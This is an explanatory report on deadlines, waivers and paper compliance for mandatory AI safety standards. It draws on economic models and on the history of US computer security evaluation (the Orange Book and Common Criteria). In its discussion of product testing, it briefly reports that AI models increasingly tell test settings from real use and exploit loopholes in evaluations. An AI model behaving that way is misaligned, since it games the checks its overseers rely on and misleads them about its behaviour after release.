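# Fixed compliance deadlines and waivers for mandatory AI safety standards

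## What are compliance deadlines, waivers and paper compliance?

A mandatory safety standard is a set of requirements that firms must legally meet to sell a product or run a service. Governments apply such standards to medical devices, chemicals, cars, railways, aircraft, banks and computer systems, and have begun to apply them to the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each standard has a compliance deadline, the date by which firms must meet it. Many also allow a regulator to grant waivers, which excuse a particular firm or product. Some firms respond to a standard by changing what they make, while others obtain the certificate and leave the product much as it was, which is usually called paper compliance.

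How strictly a regulator keeps to a deadline, and how readily it excuses firms, may well affect which of the two a firm chooses. The evidence comes from industries whose regulators use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

### The parts of a mandatory standard

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the international definition of a standard: a document, approved by a recognised body after reaching consensus, that sets rules or characteristics for repeated use. A performance standard sets what a product must do, while a design standard sets how it must be built. In their example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter,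 so a steel pipe fails no matter how well it holds water. A standard can also cover too little. If the aim is an electrically safe coffee pot, a standard for the cord alone misses the heating element, and a maker could meet it in full and still sell a dangerous pot.

A standard becomes mandatory only when a law requires firms to meet it or, in a weaker sense, when a large buyer such as a defence ministry refuses to buy anything that doesn't meet it. The law or the buyer must also specify which firms and products the duty covers.

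The compliance deadline is the date when the duty starts to bind. Between the rule's publication and the deadline, firms must decide whether to spend money on meeting the standard. An early complier is a firm that has paid to meet the standard before the deadline. A hold-out is a firm that does not prepare because it expects the deadline to move or expects a waiver.

An evaluator is an independent body that judges whether a firm has met the standard. This can be a laboratory, an auditor or, in the European Union, a "notified body" designated by a national authority. Evaluators test samples, inspect products and premises, and audit records and procedures. The alternative is self-attestation, in which the firm itself declares that it meets the standard. According to Carnahan and Phelps, self-attestation generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where authorities can punish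 the seller or pull the product off the market. Evaluators also need checking, which is done through accreditation, in which another body assesses whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

Penalties such as fines, sales bans, recalls and the loss of contracts give companies a reason to meet the deadline. Regulators tend to combine them with other measures. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products, monitors imports and shops, runs a recall system, and is backed by civil and criminal penalties.

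Agencies may also have the power to excuse firms from a rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, set out the case for and against doing so in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). General rules sometimes fit a particular situation badly, and an emergency can make compliance impossible. But an agency that excuses some firms and not others may look biased, or be biased. ACUS therefore advised agencies to treat similar firms alike, announce how long each waiver lasts, and publish written reasons where they can. It also advised agencies that keep granting the same waiver to consider rewriting the rule. ACUS uses "waiver" only where Congress has expressly authorised the agency to excuse firms, and "exemption" where the authority is implicit. The distinction makes no difference to a firm deciding whether to comply,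 so this section uses "waiver" for both.

### One audit, eight rules

Suppose a country passes a law requiring a safety audit by an outside evaluator for every large AI model sold there. A fictional developer, Larkfield, sells a model called Larkfield 3 that has not yet been audited.

The simplest rule is a *fixed deadline*, under which a requirement takes effect on a set date, such as 1 January 2030, whatever has happened by then. Larkfield must have its audit by that date even if the country has too few auditors or the regulator has not finished its guidance.

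A *conditional deadline* depends on an event. For example, the law might start the duty six months after the regulator publishes an approved method for auditing models. If the method appears on 1 March 2030, Larkfield needs its audit by 1 September, but if it never appears, the duty never starts. A *long-stop date* prevents this by setting the latest day on which the duty can begin, for example 1 January 2031, with or without a method. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a conditional start date with an outer limit for some duties under the EU's AI law, and lawyers at Cooley (2025) called this limit a "long-stop date". The final text has fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, 2026).

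Suppose Larkfield is going to miss the fixed date. With an *extension*, the legislature sets a later date, say 1 July 2030, for everyone the rule covers. Larkfield gains six months, and so do its competitors, including any that already paid for an audit.

With a *waiver*, the regulator lets only Larkfield go without an audit, perhaps because the only auditor able to examine its systems has gone bankrupt. Every other developer still needs an audit on 1 January, and if the waiver has no end date, Larkfield 3 may never be audited. A *deferral* is a waiver that expires on a stated date. If Larkfield's expires on 30 June 2030, the firm needs its audit from 1 July, the same day as under the extension, but its rivals get no extra time.

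A *grace period* keeps the compliance date but suspends penalties for a time. For example, the duty applies from 1 January, but the regulator imposes no fines until 1 April. Selling Larkfield 3 without an audit in February would be illegal. The regulator would not act, but a customer whose contract requires lawful products might. Under an extension, the sale would be legal, so that customer would have no grounds for complaint.

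*Grandfathering* excuses products that were on the market before the deadline. Larkfield 3, on sale since 2029, needs no audit, while Larkfield 4, launched in January 2030, does. The hard part is deciding when an old product has become a new one, which matters a lot for AI models because developers update them often. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) uses the phrase "grace period" for what is really grandfathering, since systems already on the market may stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

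The table sets the eight rules side by side, on the assumption that the regulator publishes its audit method on 1 March 2030.

| Rule | Who gets relief | When the relief ends | Is an unaudited Larkfield 3 illegal on 1 February 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Nobody | No relief | Yes |
| Conditional deadline | Every firm | Six months after the method appears, if it does | No |
| Conditional deadline with long-stop date | Every firm | Six months after the method appears, or 1 January 2031 if that is sooner | No |
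| Extension | Every firm | 1 July 2030 | No |
| Waiver | Larkfield | When the regulator ends it, if ever | No |
| Deferral | Larkfield | 1 July 2030 | No |
| Grace period | Every firm, from penalties only | 1 April 2030 | Yes, but without a fine |
| Grandfathering | Firms with older products | When the product changes significantly | No |

### Compliance in substance and on paper

Suppose Larkfield does hire an auditor, who finds that several hundred employees can copy the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them effectively has the model. Larkfield achieves *substantive compliance* if it changes its product or practice as the standard intends, here by limiting access to the few people who need it. It achieves only *paper compliance* if it obtains the document, score or certificate without making that change. It might negotiate a narrower audit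 that leaves out staff access, or write an access policy that nobody enforces.

On 1 January the two versions of Larkfield hold the same certificate, so a regulator cannot distinguish them by counting certificates. Paper compliance does not require fraud, since the auditor may be honest and the report accurate about everything within its scope. A firm can also fix the problem but lack a certificate because the auditors have a long queue. That firm is in breach, even though its model is safer than that of a firm that complied only on paper.

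The most direct evidence that a firm's compliance goes beyond a certificate is a test of the product itself, preferably on a sample that the firm did not pick. The US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from the supplier or from the market, test them, and report to the Commission every year. Such testing is harder for AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good result may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's behaviour after release than a pressure test is of a pipe's strength.

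An inspection can show things that a product test cannot, such as whether a factory installed the right part or whether a server room is actually locked. But as Carnahan and Phelps point out, an inspection generally provides assurance only about the items the inspector saw, or the batch they came from.

Incident rates come closest to measuring whether a safety standard achieves its purpose. If a rule on brakes works, fewer trains should overrun their signals. But serious accidents are rare in many industries, so the rates change slowly and partly by chance, and firms make other changes over the same years that can also affect them. A new duty to report incidents can also raise the recorded total while the true total falls.

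The remaining evidence is whether the change lasts. Many certification schemes include surveillance, in which the evaluator repeats some or all of the original checks to keep the certificate valid. If an auditor returns to Larkfield after a year and finds access to the weights still restricted, the change was probably real. If the restrictions appear a few weeks before each visit and lapse afterwards, the firm is complying on paper, and an auditor who visited only once would not see this.

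### What a frontier AI standard might contain

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the category differently. A safety standard for these companies might require them to assess a model's risks before release, test it for dangerous capabilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, protect its weights from theft, and report serious incidents to an authority. These duties are newer and much less settled than those for pipes or aircraft. Many began as voluntary promises in company documents called frontier safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as policies on how a developer plans to test, monitor and control its most capable models before deployment. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most such risk management was still voluntary and that a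 few jurisdictions were beginning to write parts of it into law. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the documents on 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field, but they also found some commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes standards for outside assessment as nascent and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

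### Why people who work on AI standards study other industries

Because AI has such a short record, people who design these rules look for precedents in other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a section on industries where third-party checks are mature, and Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The largest effort of this kind came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he offered to pay for case studies of standards that protect the public, whether companies had adopted them voluntarily or under regulation. Part of his reasoning was that standards usually take years to develop and spread, and AI might not allow that much time, so it would help to know in advance which problems other industries had run into.

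He wanted cases of demanding standards for high-stakes work, standards with thorough and even adversarial audits, and standards more complex than a checklist. Complexity mattered because an AI standard may need conditional rules, such as one that makes a particular safeguard compulsory if a test reveals a dangerous property. He also wanted cases of failure, such as bond credit ratings, where the agencies that certified creditworthiness misjudged it and led supposedly cautious institutions to take too much risk.

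His trial run, on farm animal welfare, suggested that the first version of a standard has an outsized influence because the people who later revise it try to keep roughly the same number of companies participating. This is a plausible worry for AI rules too, but it rests on one conversation with an expert.

The project produced several dozen studies, and Karnofsky later published a list of about forty. They range from biosafety laboratories, bank capital rules and payment card security to car crash tests and the precautions NASA took against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11. Contributors did not have to be specialists, and the default budget was at most 50 hours a study, so the collection is more useful for finding cases to study than for drawing firm conclusions. Karnofsky also warned that no other case is a perfect analogy for AI safety. His published questions for contributors cover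 who wrote the standard, who audits it, how firms game it, what it costs and what happens to a company that stops complying, but not how the start date was chosen, whether it moved, or who got a waiver.

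## Why do firms wait, and when do they believe a date?

A few months before a compliance deadline, a firm has three options. Larkfield, the fictional developer that needs an audit by 1 January 2030, can limit access to its model's weights and then pass the audit, buy a narrow audit that leaves out staff access, or do nothing and hope for a waiver. If it cares only about money, it will choose the option it expects to be cheapest. The expected costs of the narrow audit and of waiting depend on what it thinks the regulator will do.

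### Three costs

Real compliance costs C, whatever the regulator does. Paper compliance costs c + qF, where c is the price of the certificate, q is the chance that the regulator catches the firm, and F is the loss if it does. Holding out costs (1 − w)L, where w is the chance of a waiver and L is the loss if the regulator refuses one and shuts the firm out of the market. An extension would help Larkfield as much as a waiver, so w can stand for the chance of either.

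Suppose C is 100, c is 10, and F and L are both 300, in millions of dollars. The regulator grants four in five waiver requests and catches one in ten paper compliers. Holding out then costs 0.2 × 300 = 60, and paper compliance costs 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 40. Both are less than the 100 that real compliance costs, so no firm complies in substance.

Refusing waivers produces real compliance only if q also rises. If q stays the same, holding out costs the full 300 but paper compliance still costs 40, so every firm buys the certificate. The regulator can then report that the whole industry met the deadline, although no product is safer. Raising q to 0.5, for example, would produce real compliance because paper compliance would then cost 160.

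| Chance of a waiver (w) | Chance of catching paper compliance (q) | Real compliance | Paper compliance | Holding out | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | Paper |
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 300 | Paper |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 60 | Hold out |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 300 | Real |

With these costs, a firm does the real work only if w is below two thirds and q is above 0.3. If the regulator inspects much more often but keeps granting waivers, it only turns paper compliers into hold-outs.

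The required q depends on how the penalty compares with the cost of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar calculation for Indian data protection law. A firm that neglects its safeguards risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion, while compliance costs 100 million a year. Compliance is therefore cheaper once the chance that a breach occurs and is detected reaches about 3%. The paper concludes that the enforcement body's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. Larkfield's penalty is only three times the cost of compliance, so its regulator would have to catch nearly a third of paper compliers.

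The option of paper compliance can also reduce a firm's research spending years before the deadline. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models car makers that can use a "defeat device", which makes a car look clean during an emissions test. US authorities accused Volkswagen in 2015 of fitting such devices to about 480,000 cars. In the model, a firm chooses its research budget, learns whether the research worked, and then decides whether to switch the device on. If the regulator finds the device, the firm pays a penalty and must still comply, so F includes the cost of complying late. Firms are more likely to cheat when their research has failed, and those that expect to cheat spend less on research.

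### Waiting because everyone else is waiting

So far the regulator has picked w, but in practice w probably depends on how many firms are ready. The regulator can bar one supplier in twenty for missing the deadline, because its customers will go elsewhere. If all twenty miss it, a ban would leave the customers with no supplier, and they would join the firms in asking for relief.

The simplest way to put this in the model is to set w equal to the share of firms that are unready, keeping q at 0.5 so that paper compliance never pays. Larkfield complies if it expects 30% of firms to be unready, because holding out would cost 0.7 × 300 = 210. It waits if it expects 80%, because holding out would cost 0.2 × 300 = 60. The break-even share is two thirds.

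The same rule can therefore have two outcomes. If firms expect their rivals to prepare, they prepare too, almost all are ready on the day, and the regulator keeps to the date. If they expect their rivals to wait, they wait too, and the regulator grants relief. Either way, the firms' expectations turn out to be correct. Both outcomes are possible under any formula for w that puts the chance of relief below two thirds when every firm is ready and above two thirds when none is.

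Bank regulation offers some evidence that w behaves this way. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in a Bank of England working paper, call the problem "too many to fail". When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but when many fail together, a rescue becomes the regulator's better choice. Banks therefore have a reason to take the same risks. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, found that governments in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. A safety regulator has a further reason to give way, because widespread failure may mean that the standard is too hard. Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2016), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, start from the observation that agencies often check what proportion of firms can meet a stricter pollution limit before imposing it, since a higher proportion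 suggests a more feasible limit.

If some firms can comply cheaply, all of them can end up complying. Suppose the chance of relief is only 90% even when no firm is ready, and falls in proportion to the share of firms that are unready. Suppose also that 40% of firms can comply for 20 instead of 100. Holding out would cost those firms an expected 30, so they comply. The unready share drops to 60% and the chance of relief to 54%, which raises the expected cost of holding out to 138, so the remaining firms comply too. A regulator that can get a few firms ready early may therefore not need to threaten the rest much.

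Companies covered by the EU's AI law had to make this kind of guess in 2026. Talks on delaying the August deadline for high-risk systems broke down in the spring, leaving the date in place, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update*. The delay took effect only six days before the deadline, according to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026).

### A promise the regulator will want to break

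Firms have good reason to doubt a regulator that announces years ahead that it will grant no relief. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic explanation, using the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but if houses were already there, it would prefer to protect them with dams and levees. It can announce that it will never build levees, but people know that protecting them will be the sensible choice once enough of them have moved in. So they move in, and the government builds the levees.

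The general problem is what economists call time inconsistency. A plan that was best when it was made stops being best once other people have acted on their expectations. By the day of a safety deadline, the regulator can no longer change whether firms have prepared. It compares the harm of a ban with the harm of a delay, and if few firms are ready, it often chooses the delay. That comparison leaves out how expecting a delay affected firms' preparation two years earlier.

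In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises even when a policymaker takes the entire future into account and is, they wrote, hard to fault. It arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how expectations of its decision shaped earlier choices. Firms do not need to predict policy perfectly for this to happen, because a partial idea of how officials react to circumstances is enough. Kydland and Prescott proposed binding policymakers to rules, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

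Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, applied this argument to deadlines. Taken at face value, it implies that firms will never invest. Kleit, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that this is apparently untrue, since American car makers won some delay in the 1970s but eventually installed pollution controls. He argued that this is because a government is more than one actor. The agency in charge wants to enforce the standard because the legislators who oversee the agency campaigned for it. The head of government would rather relax the standard once enforcement becomes expensive, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency, and firms don't know whether this is the case.

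Kleit models a firm that can improve its product early or make up the shortfall later, which generally costs more. In his calculations, the firm does the full early work only if it thinks the chance that the head of government can step in is low enough. The cut-off was 0.545 in the most favourable case, nearer 0.43 when late work cost several times as much as early work, and about 0.15 when the government cared little about the future, as it might just before an election. He concluded that a government may have to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe its deadlines.

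### Waiting in order to move the date

In Kleit's model, a firm that decides not to comply misses the standard by a wide margin, so that enforcement would hurt enough to force the government to grant relief. If the firm fell only slightly short, the government would enforce the standard, because catching up would be cheap. Gersbach and Glazer's *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* describes the same tactic, in which firms refuse to invest and leave the regulator no choice but to void the rule.

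Firms can also hide what they are able to do. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled a regulator that sets a standard to force an industry to invent new technology but cannot commit to that standard in advance. If the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve, firms that choose their investment jointly will invest too little. In Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator then resets the standard based on the results. A monopolist that finds a cheap solution soon faces a tougher standard, so it has reason to limit its research.

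By contrast, a firm that can comply cheaply may want a strict standard because it raises its rivals' costs. Whirlpool, the appliance maker, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules. Puller found that when this motive is strong enough, a regulator that remains free to revise the standard can get more innovation than one that has committed to it in advance, which contradicts the usual advice to commit. His model is about how strict a standard is, not when it starts, but a firm that is ready early should oppose an extension for much the same reason. In a model by Du, Huang and colleagues (2024), some firms delay green technology to resist stricter regulation, while others adopt it early to gain an advantage over their rivals.

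AI companies might also want a binding rule because it would hold them to agreements they would otherwise be tempted to break. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts the model for a particular use. In this analysis, regulation can leave both better off and the technology safer by enforcing such agreements. In other cases, a weak standard makes things worse, because the general-purpose developer drops to the legal minimum, which is below the level of safety it would have chosen without any rule.

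### How much do firms doubt a date?

*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2023) estimates how likely firms thought it was that a federal rule would take effect. The 2012 US rule required coal-fired power plants to control mercury and other toxic emissions by 2015, with extensions to 2016 that regulators granted widely. Several states were challenging it in court. Other states had already passed their own mercury standards, which faced much less legal doubt. By comparing how often generators closed under the federal and state rules, the paper estimated that firms put the probability of the federal rule taking effect at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and 99.9% in 2015.

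The figures depend on the economists' model of when a plant installs equipment or shuts down, but other evidence fits them. At the start of 2012, 8.6% of the generators that the federal rule covered newly reported plans to retire by 2015, compared with 1.4% of those in states with their own standards. Firms that believed the date acted almost at once. At the low point in 2014, the estimate implies a 57% chance of escaping the rule, higher than any cut-off Kleit calculated.

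Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied an earlier US rule on sulphur dioxide, which was announced in 2005 and took effect in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that it should not cover them. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plants in those states installed fewer scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust gas, than plants elsewhere. They bought emission permits or cleaner coal, which they could stop doing at any time. The court excused only Minnesota, and plants in Florida and Texas then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey put the added cost of compliance at $252 million.

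No single plant could have changed the ruling by delaying, so these firms were probably waiting for information rather than trying to influence it. They could also catch up later, which makes waiting more attractive. If Larkfield could comply late for 150 instead of losing 300, it would prepare on time only if it thought the chance of relief was below one third.

### The case for a date that can move

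The argument so far favours a regulator that never grants waivers, provided it is right about C. Suppose it has misjudged C, and real compliance costs 400 because the necessary technology isn't ready. With no waivers and q at 0.5, paper compliance costs 160, so firms buy certificates. If the regulator catches every paper complier, paper compliance costs 310 and leaving the market costs 300, so firms leave. The public loses the product, and the regulator still has no firm that meets the standard. If a year's delay would have cut the cost of real compliance to 100, the regulator was wrong to refuse it.

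Strict regulation can also discourage the research that would make compliance cheap. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary of the study by Wang and colleagues, more aggressive regulation led more firms to adopt a green technology once it existed, but under intense competition it could stop firms from developing the technology.

Certainty does not always help the public, either. Gowrisankaran and colleagues simulated what would have happened if coal plants had learned in 2012 whether the government would enforce the mercury rule, with the odds of enforcement unchanged. Profits would have been $1.39 billion higher, but pollution would have cost $0.652 billion to $1.776 billion more, partly because fewer plants would have closed. The result would have been the opposite if plants had been unlikely to close anyway, so it may not apply to industries that few firms would leave.

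If a regulator is willing to grant waivers, a firm facing a cost of 100 will say that it faces 400. The regulator often learns about costs from the firms that want relief, and the industry in Yao's model exploits this gap in its knowledge. One way around this is to charge for waivers. If a waiver cost 100 or more, holding out would never be cheaper for the firm than complying, whatever it expected. Gersbach and Glazer found that tradeable permits can also solve the problem.

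### What the model predicts

The three-cost model and the work related to it make several predictions that the history of a regulated industry can test:

- Where a regulator refuses waivers but rarely tests products, the number of certificates should jump at the deadline while independent tests show little change.
- Where it tests products but grants waivers freely, firms should ask for relief in large numbers and do the work late.
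- Relief should depend on how many firms are unready and how hard they would be to replace. Deadlines should therefore tend to end with either nearly everyone ready or a new date, and seldom with a regulator barring half an industry.
- Firms that miss a deadline should miss it by a lot. A cluster of near misses would count against Kleit and suggest that firms were honestly trying.
- A regulator that has backed down before should get less preparation next time. Dorsey cites a study of US renewable energy mandates by Fabrizio (2012), which found that investment rose significantly less in states with a history of reversing their regulations.
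- Firms that are ready early should lobby against extensions.

The US think tank ITIF (2018) similarly says that environmental regulation stimulates innovation when, among other conditions, the threat of enforcement is credible and higher authorities are unlikely to force the regulator to relax its rules.

### What the model leaves out

Firms have a reason to make a safe product whatever the deadline, because people hurt by an unsafe one may sue even if the firm had a waiver. Suppose Larkfield expects an unfixed security problem to cost it 70 in damages, which the fix would avoid. With w at 0.8 and q at 0.1, paper compliance now costs 110 and holding out costs 130, so the firm does the work even under a lenient regulator. This may explain some of the compliance that Kleit found puzzling.

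Reputation can have a similar effect, though less dependably. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates AI developers who lose public trust when the media report their misconduct. The threat sometimes leads them to make safer products, but not when the reporting is unreliable or safety costs too much.

The model also treats a firm as a single decision-maker that cares only about money. But engineers who think a product is dangerous may fix it without waiting for a rule. They may also tell the regulator about a misleading certificate, which raises q without more inspectors.

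The biggest simplification may be the assumption that every firm knows C. A company that has never had a safety audit may not know whether compliance will cost 50 or 250, and it can find out cheaply by letting a competitor go first. From the outside, that company looks like one holding out for a waiver, so we can't tell from the number of late firms how many expected the date to move.

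## Did purchase deadlines make computer makers build more secure products?

The US government has twice required its agencies to rely on computer products that met a security standard, with deadlines of July 1992 and 1 July 2002. The number of certified products rose sharply after each deadline, but there is little evidence that the products became harder to attack. Agencies could grant themselves waivers with no end date under the first policy, but normally for no more than a year under the second.

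Both policies bound only government buyers, so manufacturers could still sell uncertified products to everyone else. A manufacturer that ignored the standard lost federal sales only if agencies refused to buy from it. The officials who could grant a waiver worked for the agency that wanted the product, so they had more reason to grant it than an outside regulator would.

### The Orange Book

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted to keep some classified information on mainframe computers that staff without security clearances also used. A Defense Department task force concluded that existing technology could not do this safely. The department spent much of the next decade paying contractors to build secure prototypes, then decided instead to publish security criteria and evaluate whatever products commercial manufacturers chose to submit. According to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of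 the Orange Book*, manufacturers disliked this less than the prospect of building to government specifications. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later created Microsoft's in-house method for developing secure software, an alternative to evaluation.

The National Security Agency (NSA) opened an evaluation centre in 1981. In August 1983 the centre published criteria, known as the Orange Book, that sorted products into seven classes.

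| Class | Name | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Little or no security |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who reads their own files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | The system also identifies each user, logs security events and keeps one user from obtaining another's leftover data |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | The system labels information by classification and keeps it from users without the right clearance |
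| B2 | Structured protection | A more rigorous design, relatively resistant to penetration |
| B3 | Security domains | Highly resistant to penetration |
| A1 | Verified design | The same features as B3, with formal methods used to check the design |

*Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) explains that each class combined a set of features with a level of assurance, meaning the evaluator's confidence that the features worked. Assurance is harder to judge than features, which are fairly easy to see, because nobody can test a complicated system exhaustively. Evaluators therefore relied on indirect evidence such as design documents and development practices. A product with thorough documentation could get a much higher rating than an identical product without it.

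The centre expected manufacturers to have their existing products rated C2, move on to B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Most never got that far, and by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems were rated B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting firm. Commercial customers had no use for the labels that B1 and the higher classes required.

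### Five years to reach C2

The centre lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy behind the slogan was the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, known as NTISSP 200, which NTISSC, an interagency committee on information security, issued on 15 July 1987. It gave federal agencies, and contractors that processed classified or sensitive information for them, five years to provide C2 protection on any system whose users were not all authorised to see everything on it. The policy did not mention a certificate, but buying a product that the centre had already rated C2 was the obvious way to comply.

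The policy also let an agency excuse a system if securing it would be prohibitively expensive or technically unsound, or would interfere with meeting operational needs on time. Almost any inconvenient upgrade could qualify on one of these grounds. An agency official first had to describe the harm and any alternative measures in writing. Agency heads were supposed to make continuous progress towards removing the need for each exception, but exceptions had no expiry date, and no outside body had to approve or even see them.

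By Lipner's count, the centre completed 2 to 4 evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, 6 in 1992, 5 in 1993, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. After that the number fell back to between 3 and 6 a year. He took the rise as a sign that the initiative had worked, at least in getting more products evaluated. He warned that the count includes some databases and network components, and that several products appear more than once because the manufacturer had successive versions evaluated.

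Completed evaluations peaked in 1994, two years after the deadline. Evaluations were slow, so some of the products that finished that year may have entered the queue well before July 1992. But completions would also have peaked late if manufacturers had waited to see whether agencies would enforce the deadline, and the count doesn't show which happened.

The counts by class are also odd for a policy that required C2.

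| Class | Evaluations completed 1984–1990 | Evaluations completed 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2 to A1 | 3 | 12 |

Evaluations at C2 rose from fewer than two a year to two and a half. Evaluations at B1, which the policy did not require, rose from about one every two years to three a year. The repeat evaluations that Lipner mentions inflate the B1 figures in particular. A B1 product also had all the C2 features, so an agency could buy one to meet the deadline. Still, if the deadline had been the main cause, more of the growth should have been at C2, which was cheaper to reach.

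### Documents written for evaluators

Some of the evaluators' demands were for real security features, and refusing a rating until a firm added them pushed it towards substantive compliance. In 1984 IBM submitted RACF, an add-on that controlled access to its mainframes, and expected a C2 rating. It got C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system down too much, but a competing product included it and received C2.

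For C2 and B1, the Orange Book asked for two manuals, test records and a modest amount of design documentation. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more, saying they could not otherwise understand the products. Manufacturers' own records were often patchy or out of date, so firms hired staff or contractors to write design documents that, in Lipner's account, satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers. This paper compliance happened even though the evaluators were strict, because they were strict about the evidence they could check and firms spent money on producing that evidence.

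The certificate might also not describe the product that agencies used. The National Research Council noted that no computer the centre had rated by 1991 included network software, although many buyers would connect theirs to a network. Adding the software to some of these computers formally voided the rating and introduced security-critical code that nobody had evaluated.

Lipner concluded that the costs of the Orange Book appeared to outweigh its benefits. He credited it with making manufacturers more aware of security and encouraging features that are now standard. But he thought it had diverted researchers and firms into dead ends, including excessive documentation and features that customers never used.

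### A second date and a narrower way out

The centre evaluated only US manufacturers' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and firms that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s governments replaced the rival schemes with an international standard called the Common Criteria. A manufacturer lists its claims about a product's security in a document called a security target, and an accredited laboratory checks them. Buyers can also write a protection profile, which sets out what they need from a type of product, such as a firewall. The standard has seven levels of assurance, from EAL1 to EAL7. In the United States, a partnership of the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, called NIAP, reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate.

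In *New Policy on Commercial Security Products Announced* (2000), the NSTISSC, successor to the committee behind the 1987 policy, set deadlines for agencies to use the new scheme. From 1 January 2001 agencies were to prefer evaluated products for national security systems, such as those that handle classified information or intelligence. From 1 July 2002 they could buy only evaluated products for those systems. The policy, NSTISSP 11, covered both security products and products with security functions, such as operating systems, databases and web browsers. The Defense Department applied the requirement to all its systems.

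The committee later became the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). Its revised fact sheet, *National Information Assurance Acquisition Policy* (2003), ruled out blanket or open-ended waivers. An agency could issue a "deferred compliance authorization" for one product and one use, normally for no more than a year. The agency had to explain why no evaluated product would do, supply evidence from a government test facility that the product was adequate, and make the product's submission for evaluation a condition of purchase. Encryption products, which had a separate validation scheme, could not get a deferral.

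| | NTISSP 200 (1987) | NSTISSP 11 (as of July 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could grant relief | An official in each agency | The head of the agency or of a major body within it, or a delegate |
| Accepted reasons | Cost, technical problems, operational need | No evaluated product met the need |
| Time limit | None | Normally one year |
| Coverage | Not limited | One product for one use |
| What the manufacturer had to do | Nothing | Submit the product for evaluation |
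| Record outside the agency | None | Copy sent to the NSA |

The second policy's biggest improvement was probably the duty it placed on the manufacturer. A deferral required the firm to start an evaluation, whereas an exception under the 1987 policy removed the need for one, at least for that sale. The second policy still had gaps. Agencies continued to judge their own requests, and the fact sheet set no limit on renewals. If a product failed its evaluation during the deferral, the committee recommended removing it, but the agency's chief information officer could keep it and accept the risk. Products that agencies had bought before the deadline were grandfathered.

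### The firms that had already paid

Oracle, the database company, complied early and had put its core products through 14 evaluations by March 2002. Its chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, was worried that the government would not keep to the July deadline. In the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002), she said that many vendors had avoided earlier security requirements by obtaining waivers and were now resisting NSTISSP 11. She said that firms that had done the right thing for years were "feeling like dupes", and that one large intelligence agency, which she did not name, had opted out of the policy.

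She explained the low number of compliant vendors much like the self-fulfilling expectations in the previous section. She argued that vendors skipped evaluations because the government was not serious about them, and that the government was not serious because so few vendors had done them. She wanted no waivers at all. Some vendors that had made no effort for ten years were now asking for them, arguing that the market offered too few evaluated products.

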